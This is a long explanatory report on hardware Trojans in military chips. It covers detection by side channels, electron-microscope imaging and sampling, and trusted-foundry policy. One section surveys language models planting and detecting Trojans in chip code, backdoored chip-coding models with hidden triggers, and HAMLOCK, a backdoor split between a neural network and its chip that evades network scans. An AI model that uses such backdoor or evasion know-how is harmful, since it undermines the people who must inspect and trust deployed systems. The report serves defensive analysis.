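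One newer technique sends a radio signal at the chip and measures the reflection. Switching inside the chip changes its electrical impedance, which alters the reflected signal. *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) tested this with physical measurements from outside the chip. *ChipletQuake* (2025) instead uses a sensor built from ordinary logic in one part of a device to detect impedance changes in another. In one test, it compared 500 measurements of a clean encryption circuit with 500 of a version whose Trojan leaked the key. It also compared two sets of measurements from the clean circuit to check how much the readings varied without a Trojan.

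In that experiment, the researchers could load the clean and altered circuits into the same region of one device, which largely removes manufacturing variation from the comparison. A weapons inspector usually can't do this and has to compare a suspect missile chip with a different chip.

#### When no clean chip exists

If a foundry has altered the masks, the stencils that print the circuit, every chip in the batch will contain the same Trojan. A fingerprint taken from that batch will include the Trojan's effect, so every chip will match it. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by taking the reference chips apart to check them, but their method fails if that inspection misses the Trojan. Looking for odd chips within a batch works only if some of them are clean.

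Researchers have tried using predictions in place of a clean chip. *LASCA* starts from the signal delays that design software calculates before manufacture. A neural network learns how a production run differs from those calculations, and the inspector looks for delays that don't match the network's predictions. The method found close to 90 percent of Trojans, but only in simulation.

Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, describe a method that doesn't need a clean chip for comparison. They record a chip's electromagnetic emissions and use statistical software to sort the recordings into groups. If the recordings form two distinct groups, something inside the chip may have switched on. They tested this on encryption circuits with four different Trojans and found a clear separation between recordings with no Trojan and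 recordings with an active one. However, the Trojan has to activate while the inspector is recording, and the inspector doesn't know what triggers it.

### Photographing the circuit

An inspector who looks directly at the circuit can search for a Trojan without triggering it. The fullest public test of this approach is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in which one team planted changes and another tried to find them. Walendy, e7p and Becker say in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that industry knows the techniques fairly well but that few detailed case studies are public.

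The researchers used four chips that Thorben Moos had designed for his doctorate, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. They could not add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos instead made ten changes to each chip's design files, 40 in total among about 3.4 million cells. A second team received the real chips and the altered files and had to find the differences.

A standard cell is a ready-made arrangement of transistors that performs one simple operation. Designers build most of a digital chip from a library of a few hundred types of cell. Moos made two kinds of change. In four places on each chip, the file showed an empty filler cell where the chip had a working one, as if someone had added logic to the chip. In the other six places, the file listed a different type of cell from the one on the chip.

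The inspectors milled away most of the silicon from the back of each chip, then removed more with a chemical etch to expose the bottom layer, where the cells are. They took thousands of pictures of this layer with a scanning electron microscope (4,225 for the 65-nanometer chip), joined them into one image and lined it up with the design file. Software then cut out each cell and compared it with others that were supposed to be the same type. To find added cells, it looked for vias, the small vertical metal connections that a working cell has and a filler cell lacks.

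| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area inspected | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Analysis time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

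The inspectors found all 30 changes on the three older chips and missed three on the newest. The 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, were few enough for a person to check. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28-nanometer chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The researchers expected a clean room and a microscope designed for chips to improve the results. The analysis ran on ordinary computers.

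These results are encouraging for anyone worried about a dishonest foundry, because most useful Trojans need several changes and an inspector has to spot only one. Adding cells to empty space, which gives an attacker the most freedom, was also the easiest change to detect.

But the chips were tiny. The 28-nanometer chip covered less than one square millimeter and still took 36 hours to photograph. At that rate, photographing a processor of 100 square millimeters with one microscope would take about five months. The inspectors also examined only the bottom layer, so they would probably have missed a Trojan that changed only the wiring above it.

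#### Cells that look the same

Moos had chosen his changes at random, but a real attacker would choose the ones that are hardest to see. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out whether the misses came from poor image quality or from the cells themselves. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples to remove dirt and noise, then compared the positions of the vias.

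Some cells with different functions had identical patterns. The 28-nanometer library had five such pairs, and the 90- and 40-nanometer libraries had one each. The 65-nanometer library had none, but its closest pair scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In most of the look-alike pairs, the two cells do opposite things. For example, one passes a signal through unchanged, while the other turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0.

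A better microscope therefore won't solve the whole problem. The new method found all 24 replaced cells from the original experiment, including the three the first team had missed. On the 28-nanometer chip, it cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91, but on the 65-nanometer chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright blemishes for vias. The method also cannot tell a perfect look-alike from the real cell.

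Dorschel and colleagues then designed a backdoor using only look-alike cells. In a small processor called Ibex, they swapped two cells in a 28-nanometer version and three in a 65-nanometer version, without moving any wires. The modified processor treated every program as if it had full privileges. They checked the designs by computer but did not have the chips made.

This backdoor has no trigger, so a tester would expose it by running any program that tried to read forbidden memory. The researchers say that a version with a trigger would need many more swaps. Such an attack on a missile's steering chip would be limited in the same way, because a permanently inverted signal would probably cause a malfunction in ordinary tests unless it affected something the tests didn't check.

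Designers can also leave look-alike cells out of the chip, so that an attacker can't swap one cell for another unnoticed. For the 28-nanometer processor, this meant avoiding nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013 percent and its power draw by 0.022 percent.

#### Changes to the silicon itself

Becker and colleagues had described an even less visible Trojan in 2013. Chipmakers add traces of elements called dopants to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Each region of a transistor needs one of two kinds of dopant, and swapping them can make a gate give the same output whatever its input. The attacker adds no gates or wires, so pictures of the wiring layers look normal.

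They applied this idea to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such numbers as encryption keys. The generator encrypts a changing 128-bit value with a secret 128-bit key, and an outsider normally has one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of guessing the result. The Trojan fixes the key and most of the changing value, so that only as many bits stay random as the attacker chooses. With 32 random bits, a computer testing a billion possibilities a second could try them all in about 4 seconds.

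The generator's output still looks random because the encryption scrambles it, and it passed the generator's self-test and a standard set of NIST statistical tests. The Trojan needs no trigger, because weak keys cause no visible fault. In a weapon, it could help someone read or forge encrypted messages, but it would not steer anything by itself.

Becker and colleagues believed that optical inspection could not detect these changes. The next year, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope could detect them. The microscope's beam charges the chip's surface, and the charge drains at different rates depending on the dopants underneath. Metal contacts above different dopants therefore look brighter or darker.

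The test chip had 180-nanometer features, much larger than those in Puschner's chips. The inspector has to photograph an extra layer and may need up to 16 times as many pictures of it to tell all the combinations of dopants apart. Dorschel and colleagues expect that photographing a whole modern chip this well would be expensive and difficult. Equipment is still improving. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026), an abstract for an October conference, describes a machine that both mills and photographs a chip, so that air doesn't contaminate the surface between the two steps. The machine is meant for diagnosing faulty chips, and the abstract does not report a search for Trojans.

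A dopant Trojan is therefore detectable in principle, but an inspector has to suspect one and do the extra work. Someone who knows which part of the chip generates the keys could examine only that area.

#### X-rays and infrared light

Ideally, an inspector would look inside every chip without damaging it. The X-ray machines that laboratories use to catch counterfeits can show whether a package contains the right piece of silicon, but they can't show individual gates. A synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces an intense X-ray beam, can make much finer images, but few inspectors have access to one. Dorschel and colleagues consider the electron microscope more realistic.

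Infrared imaging is cheaper, and because infrared light passes through silicon, an inspector can use it to view a circuit from the back. But its wavelength is much longer than the features on a modern chip, which blurs the details. A chip repeats the same few types of cell, so *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) proposes trying to recognize each type by how it looks at several wavelengths, without seeing every transistor. The paper demonstrates the idea only in theory.

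### How many chips must an inspector destroy?

Because detailed imaging destroys a chip, the inspector has to judge the rest of a batch from a sample. If a fraction *p* of a large batch contains Trojans, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one tampered chip, the inspector has to reduce this to 5 percent, which takes a sample of about 3/*p* chips when *p* is small.

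| Share of chips with a Trojan | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The first row describes a foundry that altered the masks, so every chip made from them has the Trojan and inspecting one is enough. The last two rows are closer to the case of a broker or thief who slips a few tampered chips into a good shipment. If one chip in an order of 1,000 is bad, the inspector would have to destroy 950 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

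These numbers hold only if the inspector recognizes every Trojan on sight. If the inspector misses half of them, as Puschner's team did with replaced cells at 28 nanometers, catching a Trojan present in 1 percent of chips means examining about 600. Imaging and analysis took about 40 hours per chip for the 28-nanometer design. At that rate, one microscope working around the clock would need about 16 months for 299 chips.

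A clean sample also doesn't rule out a smaller attack. If 299 chips from an order of 10,000 pass, the inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of the order contains Trojans, but that could still be almost 100 chips. Sampling is good at catching an attacker who has to tamper with a large share of the chips to disable many weapons together, but it will almost certainly miss the one chip needed to reach a particular aircraft.

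The arithmetic also depends on choosing the chips at random. A saboteur who could pick the samples, as the counterfeiter Hong Dark did with its memory chips, would submit only clean ones.

With fingerprinting, an inspector can screen a whole batch by destroying only a few chips. The inspector measures those few electrically, takes them apart to confirm that they are clean, and then compares the other chips' measurements with theirs. This could catch a substitute chip with a noticeably different circuit, even if it was the only bad chip in the batch, but it would miss a Trojan too small to stand out from manufacturing variation.

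### When the design file already contains the Trojan

Comparing a chip with its design file shows only whether the foundry built what the file describes. If a designer, an outside supplier or a corrupted design tool put the Trojan in the file, an honest foundry will build it into the chip, and every cell will match the file. Puschner's team limited its study to tampering at the factory or in transit, and assumed that every earlier step was free of tampering. Dorschel and colleagues made the same assumption.

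The backdoor in the ProASIC3 was part of Actel's own design, so an inspector comparing the chip with Actel's layout would have found no differences.

Most of the other methods have the same weakness. Directed tests start from a netlist that the tester believes is clean, and a Trojan in that netlist would look like part of the normal circuit. The expected outputs also come from the design, so a wrong output could pass unless the tester checked it against a separate specification. A side-channel fingerprint would include the Trojan's power draw because the reference chips would contain the Trojan too.

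Without a trustworthy file, an inspector can still reconstruct the circuit from the images and try to work out what each part is for. That is realistic for a simple chip from the 1980s. On a chip with a million cells, the inspector would have to recognize a few dozen malicious gates among many legitimate ones whose purpose may also be unclear.

Looking for this kind of Trojan is usually easier in the design code, before manufacture, and researchers have begun to use language models for the task. But checking the code can't reveal a change in dopants or a cell that a foundry worker swaps later. A buyer who distrusts both the designer and the foundry has to check the code and the chip, and make sure that nobody altered the design file on its way to the foundry.

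An FPGA needs a different check, because images of its silicon don't show whether its configuration file has been altered. The inspector has to verify the file itself and repeat the check whenever a depot reloads it.

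## Does AI make hardware Trojans easier to plant or to find?

AI makes hardware Trojans easier both to plant and to find, and the public experiments don't show which side gains more. Language models can write working Trojans into the code for small chips, and other language models can find most Trojans of a kind they have seen before. All of this work stops at the design stage, before anyone makes a chip. It also doesn't solve most of an attacker's other problems, such as getting into a chip company and sending an order to a fielded weapon. An attack called HAMLOCK partly addresses the second problem by using a picture as the order. It hides half of the backdoor in the neural network that the chip runs.

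### A chip as text

Engineers describe most digital chips at register-transfer level (RTL), using code that states what each part of the circuit stores and how those values change on each clock tick. They write this code in a language such as Verilog, which looks much like software. One RTL statement can turn into thousands of gates in the netlist, according to *TrojanLoC*.

This stage suits language models because the design is still compact text, with names that hint at what each signal does. Models can learn from public examples, and a compiler and simulator quickly show whether a change works. Older detectors usually convert the code into a graph of how data moves through the circuit, then search the graph with a neural network. The conversion loses some of the code's meaning and sometimes fails. In the tests for *TrojanLoC*, one graph-based detector could not process 14 percent of the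 designs, and another 21 percent.

Language models have more trouble with large chips. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) attributes this to the complexity of the designs, limits on how much code a model can take in at once, and model answers that the evidence doesn't support. The researchers therefore give the model only the security-relevant parts of the chip, then use conventional tools to check the possible problems it flags.

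### Using AI to write Trojans

In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to add Trojans to four designs: a memory block, a serial port, an encryption unit and a processor. Each model had to plant four types of Trojan in each design, which made 64 tasks. Software checked that the altered design compiled and still worked normally, and then a detector checked it for Trojans. A model whose Trojan failed could try again up to four times.

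| Model | Undetected on the first try (of 16) | Undetected within four tries (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 4 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 11 |

Overall, 36 percent of the tasks produced a working Trojan that the detector missed. Claude did no better than the others at first but used the detector's feedback much more effectively. All four models are older than today's best, so the results may understate what an attacker could do now.

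Sreekumar and colleagues count the other 64 percent as detected, but this overstates the detector's performance because it includes the roughly 40 percent of tasks in which the altered design failed to compile or stopped doing its normal job. The detector caught working Trojans in only about a quarter of the tasks. It still did much better than GNN4TJ, the older detector it was based on, finding seven of 14 Trojans from an earlier language-model experiment when GNN4TJ found none.

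In *CITADEL*, Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to plant 15 Trojans in five designs, including an encryption unit and a simple processor. All 15 compiled, and all caused the intended harm when the researchers supplied the trigger. They stayed dormant in up to 100,000 random tests, but this is easy to pass, since a Trojan with a trigger of only 20 bits would stay dormant through 100,000 tests about nine times out of ten.

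Thangellamudi and colleagues also claim that their Trojans evade existing detectors, but they did not test them against any, so there is no detection rate to compare with *TrojanGYM*'s. The AI saved an expert a lot of work, but the expert still had to choose the type of weakness and the exact signal to alter, and then write the tests that set off each Trojan. Neither team manufactured a chip.

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this doesn't reliably prevent misuse. Sreekumar's team left out GPT-5 because they expected it to refuse, yet it worked best for the *CITADEL* team. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) reports that models sometimes refuse legitimate security work while complying with disguised harmful requests.

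### Using AI to find Trojans

For *TrojanLoC*, researchers collected about 4,000 clean designs and had GPT-4.1 add Trojans to them, producing more than 16,000 infected versions. They removed comments and signal names that would have revealed the Trojans. They then used a language model trained on chip code to turn each design into a list of numbers. They trained a simpler program on the lists from 80 percent of the designs to tell clean from infected, and tested it on the rest.

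They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of Trojans found. A perfect score is 1. The table also gives the score for recognizing clean designs. The last row is a comparison calculated from the share of designs that were infected, about 80 percent.

| Detector | Method | Score for infected designs | Score for clean designs |
|---|---|---|---|
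| GNN4TJ | Graph | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| TrojanSAINT | Graph | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | Asking a general chatbot | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| TrojanLoC | Language model trained on chip code | 0.98–0.99 | 0.93–0.96 |
| None | Calling every design infected | 0.89 | 0 |

TrojanSAINT scored 0.88, slightly below the 0.89 a program could get by raising an alarm every time. The scores for clean designs are more informative, because nearly all the code a company checks will be clean. The published figures for one version of TrojanLoC imply that it wrongly flagged about 4 percent of clean modules. On a chip with 1,000 modules, one of them infected, it would raise about 40 false alarms along with the real one.

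That would still save a reviewer a lot of reading. The detector can also rank individual lines of code by how suspicious they look, and the malicious lines were consistently in the top 3 to 5 percent.

However, the test Trojans came from the same AI model as the training Trojans, and an attacker might use another model or write the Trojan by hand. Such detectors are known to do worse on unfamiliar designs. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) tested two common kinds of classifier on 16 circuits. Both scored worse when the training data excluded a whole family of related circuits.

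In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about chip security and runs standard design tools. They tested it on one small encryption block containing a Trojan. The Trojan leaked the secret key through a status light after receiving three particular bytes in a row. The chance of triggering it by accident was about 1 in 17 million per clock tick.

VeriChat found seven memory cells that the block didn't need. It then wrote a test containing the right bytes, and the key leaked. Someone testing a finished chip would have to guess those bytes, but VeriChat could read them in the code.

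VeriChat then used formal verification, a mathematical search for any input that makes the circuit break a stated rule. The rule was that the status light must stay off, and the search found a violation. This check is powerful because it doesn't depend on luck, but someone has to think of the right rule. This kind of search also covers only a limited number of clock ticks, and a one-gigahertz chip gets through 3.6 trillion in an hour, so it could miss a Trojan triggered by a slow timer.

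This was an easy test, because the suspicious cells had names such as "trojan_armed." It used one Trojan in one block and no rival detector, so it doesn't give a detection rate. The 87.73 percent in the paper's summary is the share of factual claims that VeriChat got right in its answers to 40 questions. The next best chatbot scored more than 23 percentage points lower. Neither VeriChat nor TrojanLoC involved a manufactured chip.

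### AI inside the design tools

Engineers also use language models for ordinary design work. *HardSecBench* (2026) reports that models are writing more of the code for practical hardware and firmware projects, and *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* describes them as increasingly relevant to chip design software. These are general descriptions, not counts of commercial chips, so they don't show how much of a weapon's electronics AI may have helped design.

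Wider use of AI to design hardware could add flaws that nobody planted. *HardSecBench* found that leading models wrote noticeably safer code when the request included even a generic reminder about security. An engineer who leaves out the reminder may get a working circuit with a poorly protected test port, which an attacker could use much as one could use the ProASIC3's factory test key.

An attacker could also corrupt the AI model itself. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) deals with chip-coding models secretly trained to insert a Trojan when a request contains a certain trigger. An honest engineer using such a model could unknowingly put the Trojan into a design, and the attacker would not have to enter the company. The researchers' defense worked when 1 to 10 percent of the training data was malicious. They had not yet extended it to attackers who hide the trigger in the description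 of what the circuit should do.

### HAMLOCK: half in the network, half in the chip

A neural network that recognizes objects gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. In an ordinary backdoor, an attacker alters the network so that a small mark in the picture produces a wrong answer. Inspectors can search the network for traces of the link between the mark and the wrong answer.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) moves part of the link into the chip. The attack alters one to three of the network's neurons so that they react strongly to the mark, while the network as a whole still gives the right answer. A small hidden circuit monitors those neurons and, when they react, raises the score of the answer the attacker wants.

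The researchers tried this on four standard image collections, including handwritten digits and road signs. With the altered chip, the one-neuron version fooled the system on every marked image, and the three-neuron version on 93 to 100 percent. Without the altered chip, the same networks gave the attacker's answer at most 0.6 percent of the time. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than three percentage points.

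They then tried several checks on HAMLOCK and, for most of them, on a stealthy backdoor that existed only in software.

| Check | Result against HAMLOCK | Result against the software-only backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the network for tampering (Neural Cleanse, MNTD) | Found nothing | Found nothing |
| Watching the network's internal reactions (IBD-PSC, TED) | About as good as guessing | Caught 81 to 100 percent of marked images |
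| Watching only the answers (STRIP, BBCal) | Little better than guessing, even with the altered chip | Little better than guessing |
| Retraining or trimming the network | The attack still worked at least 89 percent of the time | Not compared |

The second row shows how splitting the backdoor between the network and the chip helps the attacker. Those two checks can catch a backdoor that sits entirely in the network, but they were run on HAMLOCK's network without the chip. On its own, that network still gives the right answers for marked images.

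Amgain and colleagues designed the hidden circuit with commercial tools but did not manufacture it. The circuit added at most 0.1 percent to the chip's area. It raised power draw by up to 3.4 percent in one very compact chip design and by 0.05 percent or less in the other two. They argued that hardware tests would miss a circuit this small, but they did not run any.

#### Why this matters for weapons that recognize targets

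An attacker would have trouble sending an order to a hidden circuit in a missile's steering chip. A weapon that recognizes targets with a neural network is easier to reach because it has a camera or other sensor, and anyone in its view could show it a mark that acts as the order. An army could paint the mark on its own vehicles so that enemy weapons ignored them, which would be a way of disabling those weapons on order.

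The opposite trick, a mark that made a bus look like a tank, would come closer to directing the weapon, because the attacker could choose which bus to mark long after the chip had left the factory. But the attacker could not send the weapon to the bus, so it would have to be searching that area already, and its operators would have to let it attack whatever it identified as a tank.

The experiments also did not reproduce battlefield conditions. The researchers added the marks to image files as squares of three by three pixels. They did not test painted marks, which would look different depending on distance, angle, rain and dust. The attacker also has to alter both the network and the chip. A company that makes a custom chip and loads the customer's network onto it could do both, but a foundry without access to the network could not.

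Several defenses could still work. An inspector with a trusted layout could photograph a sample chip and look for the extra cells. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the *HAMLOCK* researchers, recommended examining the finished silicon and suggested monitoring the network's internal behavior while it runs. A weapon could run a second network on another maker's chip and hold fire when the two networks disagree. If the owner can load a newly trained network without the chipmaker's help, doing so would remove half of the backdoor.

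### Which side benefits more?

The experiments provide little evidence about large chips. The standard test circuits have hundreds to thousands of gates, of which 2 to 46 belong to the Trojan, according to *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026). Even the tiny chips that Puschner's team photographed were far larger. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that nobody has yet built dedicated language-model defenses for devices that combine several vendors' chips in one package. Larger designs make both attack and defense harder, because an attacker has to understand the design well enough to make the payload useful, and a defender has more code to search.

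Attackers can practice against any detector they can obtain, as Claude's improvement from 2 successes to 11 shows. But in that experiment the models received the detector's confidence scores after each failure. A military contractor can withhold that feedback by keeping its detector private, and can combine it with others that work differently. TrojanGYM tested its Trojans only on graph-based detectors, so it is unclear how many would get past a detector that reads the code directly.

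The defender has more time than the attacker, who must commit to one version of the Trojan when the design goes to the foundry. The defender can keep the code and search it again whenever a better detector appears, even after the weapon is in service, though finding a Trojan that late would mean replacing the chips.

AI helps an attacker most by reducing the skill needed to write a Trojan. This is useful to someone who already has access to the code, such as a junior engineer or a contractor at a company that sells ready-made design blocks. It helps an outsider much less, because they still have to get the altered code into a chip and the chip into the right weapon.

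The defender's advantage also depends on having readable code. A contractor designing a new missile chip should have the code for its own work and can require suppliers to provide theirs. A depot buying a replacement for a 30-year-old part often has no design file, so it couldn't use these detectors.

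## What do trusted foundries protect, and what do they leave exposed?

Trusted foundries protect custom military chips from tampering during manufacture and keep classified designs secret. They leave most of a weapon's electronics exposed, because most military chips are ordinary commercial products from other factories. The Pentagon has paid for research into using factories it doesn't trust, but few of the results have become routine protections. Congress has also banned certain Chinese chips and circuit boards, but the bans only restrict where a part comes from, so they would not stop a supplier in an approved country from tampering with it.

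### How the program began

In 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure the supply of chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Pentagon and NSA started the Trusted Foundry program the next year. IBM received the contract without competition because it was the only US-based company that could make the advanced chips they needed, according to Mak's GAO testimony to Congress, *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015).

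In 2006 the program opened to companies with older technology. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits these companies, whose sites and staff need security clearances. By August 2014 there were 64 accredited suppliers, 16 of which could manufacture chips. But industry officials told GAO that contractors rarely used any supplier except IBM, mainly because the others lacked IBM's technology.

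DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* web page lists accredited chip designers, mask makers, brokers, packaging plants and test laboratories as well as foundries. A trusted source must keep an unbroken chain of custody, prevent tampering and reverse engineering, and face no reasonable threat to its ability to supply. A contractor could therefore use cleared suppliers to design a missile's steering chip, make its masks, manufacture it and test it. The clearances make a saboteur less likely at each stage, but they are checks on people and buildings and don't show what is on the chip.

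### What happened when IBM sold its factories

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a company based in the United States but owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, and the sale closed in July 2015. The Pentagon had designed its strategy to block malicious circuits and protect secrets. It had no plan for losing its only advanced supplier, even though the Defense Science Board had complained in 2005 that the department dealt with supply problems only as they arose. Mak told Congress that there was no near-term alternative to the former IBM plants.

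GlobalFoundries kept making trusted chips, so the feared loss of access did not happen. It later won a ten-year contract worth $3.1 billion, which I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* describes as the third ten-year deal in a row. Its accredited factories are in Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont.

But the company's business decisions limited what the Pentagon could buy. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing chips with 7-nanometer features, which left secure American production at 14 nanometers, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program*. The foundry was as trustworthy as before, but the company had decided that the next generation was not worth the money, and the Pentagon bought too few chips to change that decision.

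### How many military chips does the program cover?

The program covers only a small minority of military chips. An independent panel of 27 experts reviewed the Pentagon's approach in 2023 and found that the "vast majority" of its chip purchases bypass the trusted suppliers, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD releases findings from independent panel review of Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*. The panel's summary gave no percentage, but Markoff reported in *The New York Times* in 2009 that secure American facilities made about 2 percent of the more than $3.5 billion worth of chips bought each year for military equipment. That figure is old and measures spending, so the share of individual chips could be quite different.

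Coverage is low because the Pentagon's rule requires an accredited supplier only for custom chips, those designed, made or adapted for a particular military use. The panel's slides, the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, call custom chips a "last resort" for needs that no commercial part can meet. The rule does not cover ordinary memory chips or FPGAs sold to anyone, such as the ProASIC3. A trusted foundry would not have removed the ProASIC3's backdoor anyway, because Actel had put it in the design.

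### Measuring trust instead of assuming it

The Pentagon's alternative, which it calls microelectronics quantifiable assurance, is to assume that no factory is safe and look for evidence about the chip itself. Engineers collect data throughout the chip's design and manufacture, and an independent reviewer uses it to judge whether the chip is sound. For the missile chip, a contractor might record a digital fingerprint of the layout file, confirm that the mask maker used the same file, and compare photographs of a few finished chips with the layout.

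This approach could make it possible to use any commercial factory, including the most advanced ones. It could also catch a corrupt employee with a valid clearance. However, the tests can miss very small changes and any Trojan that was already in the design file.

Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, called the choice between the two approaches a "false dichotomy." Her panel recommended trusted foundries for classified chips, export controls for sensitive ones, and quantifiable assurance for chips that need stronger protection against tampering. The division makes sense because a foundry worker who copies a classified layout leaves no trace on the chip for measurements to detect.

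Putting this into practice has been slow. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the Pentagon hoped to make classified chips in several advanced factories by 2019. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) found the new approach three years behind the schedule Congress had set. It attributed the delay to the pandemic and the difficulty of developing and staffing new procedures.

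### Can a chip be made safely in an untrusted factory?

Much of the research behind this idea came from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. Its TRUST program, which began in 2007, gave teams chips and designs with planted Trojans to find. In a later program, IRIS, researchers tried the harder task of working out a chip's function without its design file. They also tried to predict a chip's lifespan from a few samples. IRIS also led to a scanning infrared microscope, which SRI International delivered to a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, in 2014.

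DARPA launched SHIELD in 2014 to detect counterfeit chips. It planned to put a tag about a tenth of a millimeter across inside each chip's package, for less than a cent. The tag would hold an encryption key and sensors that recorded tampering, and an inspector could read it with a handheld probe. It would not be connected to the main chip's circuit, so it could expose a re-marked part but not a Trojan in a genuine one. SHIELD tags have not become a standard part of military chips. The Pentagon's 2026 plans for circuit boards rely on certificates, manufacturing records and laboratory tests instead.

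#### Split manufacturing

In split manufacturing, two factories make different parts of a chip. An advanced foundry that the customer doesn't trust makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. A trusted factory, which can use older equipment, adds the upper wiring. A saboteur at the first foundry would see the gates in a missile's steering chip but not all the connections between them, so they would struggle to find the wires that carry steering commands. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began funding work on split manufacturing in 2011.

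Split manufacturing is vulnerable because design software places connected gates close together to keep the wires short. In *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013), Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this pattern and similar clues to guess 96 percent of the missing connections correctly in a set of small test circuits. A designer can scatter the gates or move more wires to the upper layers, but this makes the chip larger or slower. The two factories also have to line up their layers precisely, and the trusted factory has to accept another company's half-finished wafers.

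#### Logic locking

Logic locking hides a circuit's function by adding gates that need a secret key. Suppose an engineer adds 64 gates to the steering chip, each controlled by one bit of the key. A gate passes its signal unchanged if its key bit is right and swaps the signal's 0s and 1s if the bit is wrong. The foundry makes the chip without knowing the key, and the owner loads the key afterward. As with a 64-bit trigger, trying every key would take centuries.

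An attacker with the locked design and one working chip can often find the key without trying every possibility. A logic solver finds an input for which two possible keys give different outputs. The attacker feeds that input to the working chip, sees the correct output, and discards every key that would give a different one. A single round can eliminate an enormous number of keys. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015) unlocked 418 of 441 test circuits this way in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Encryption Algorithms*.

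Later designers built locks that let an attacker rule out very few keys in each round. But in many of these, a wrong key spoils the output for only a few inputs, so the chip still works nearly all the time. Some also contain a block of gates that an attacker can recognize and remove. A missile chip has one advantage over a commercial one, since an enemy can't buy a working copy and would need to steal or capture one.

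Neither logic locking nor split manufacturing is publicly known to protect a weapon in service. Both also assume that the designer is honest.

### The Secure Enclave award

The US government has also paid for more secure production at home. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to make advanced chips for the military in Intel's American factories. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel and counted $3.2 billion of Secure Enclave money toward the price. Intel said it would still carry out the program.

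Secure Enclave could address both problems that followed from IBM's sale by giving the Pentagon an advanced supplier besides GlobalFoundries. It also ties the military to Intel, whose chipmaking business lost billions of dollars in 2023 and 2024. The program covers only manufacturing, so it offers no added protection against a Trojan in a purchased design block.

### What the new bans cover

Congress has passed two bans that the Pentagon must soon apply, one on chips and one on circuit boards. Starting December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of the 2023 defense authorization act bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies: the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban also covers their affiliates and any other company that the government links to a hostile state. For critical systems it extends to connected equipment, so an agency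 might not be able to buy a drone's ground station if the drone contains a banned chip.

The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a rule proposed in February, would require sellers to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their chips and certify the result. A contractor that later found or suspected a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it. The ban would cover even the smallest purchases, but commercial products with no alternative source would be exempt for another year.

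The law also exempts replacement parts for equipment bought before the ban. This is practical, because a depot can't redesign an old radar to avoid one memory chip. But it leaves the rule weakest in the repair supply chain, which the Defense Science Board considered the most attractive target. A certificate is reliable only if the seller knows what is in the product, and a forger can print any company's name on a chip.

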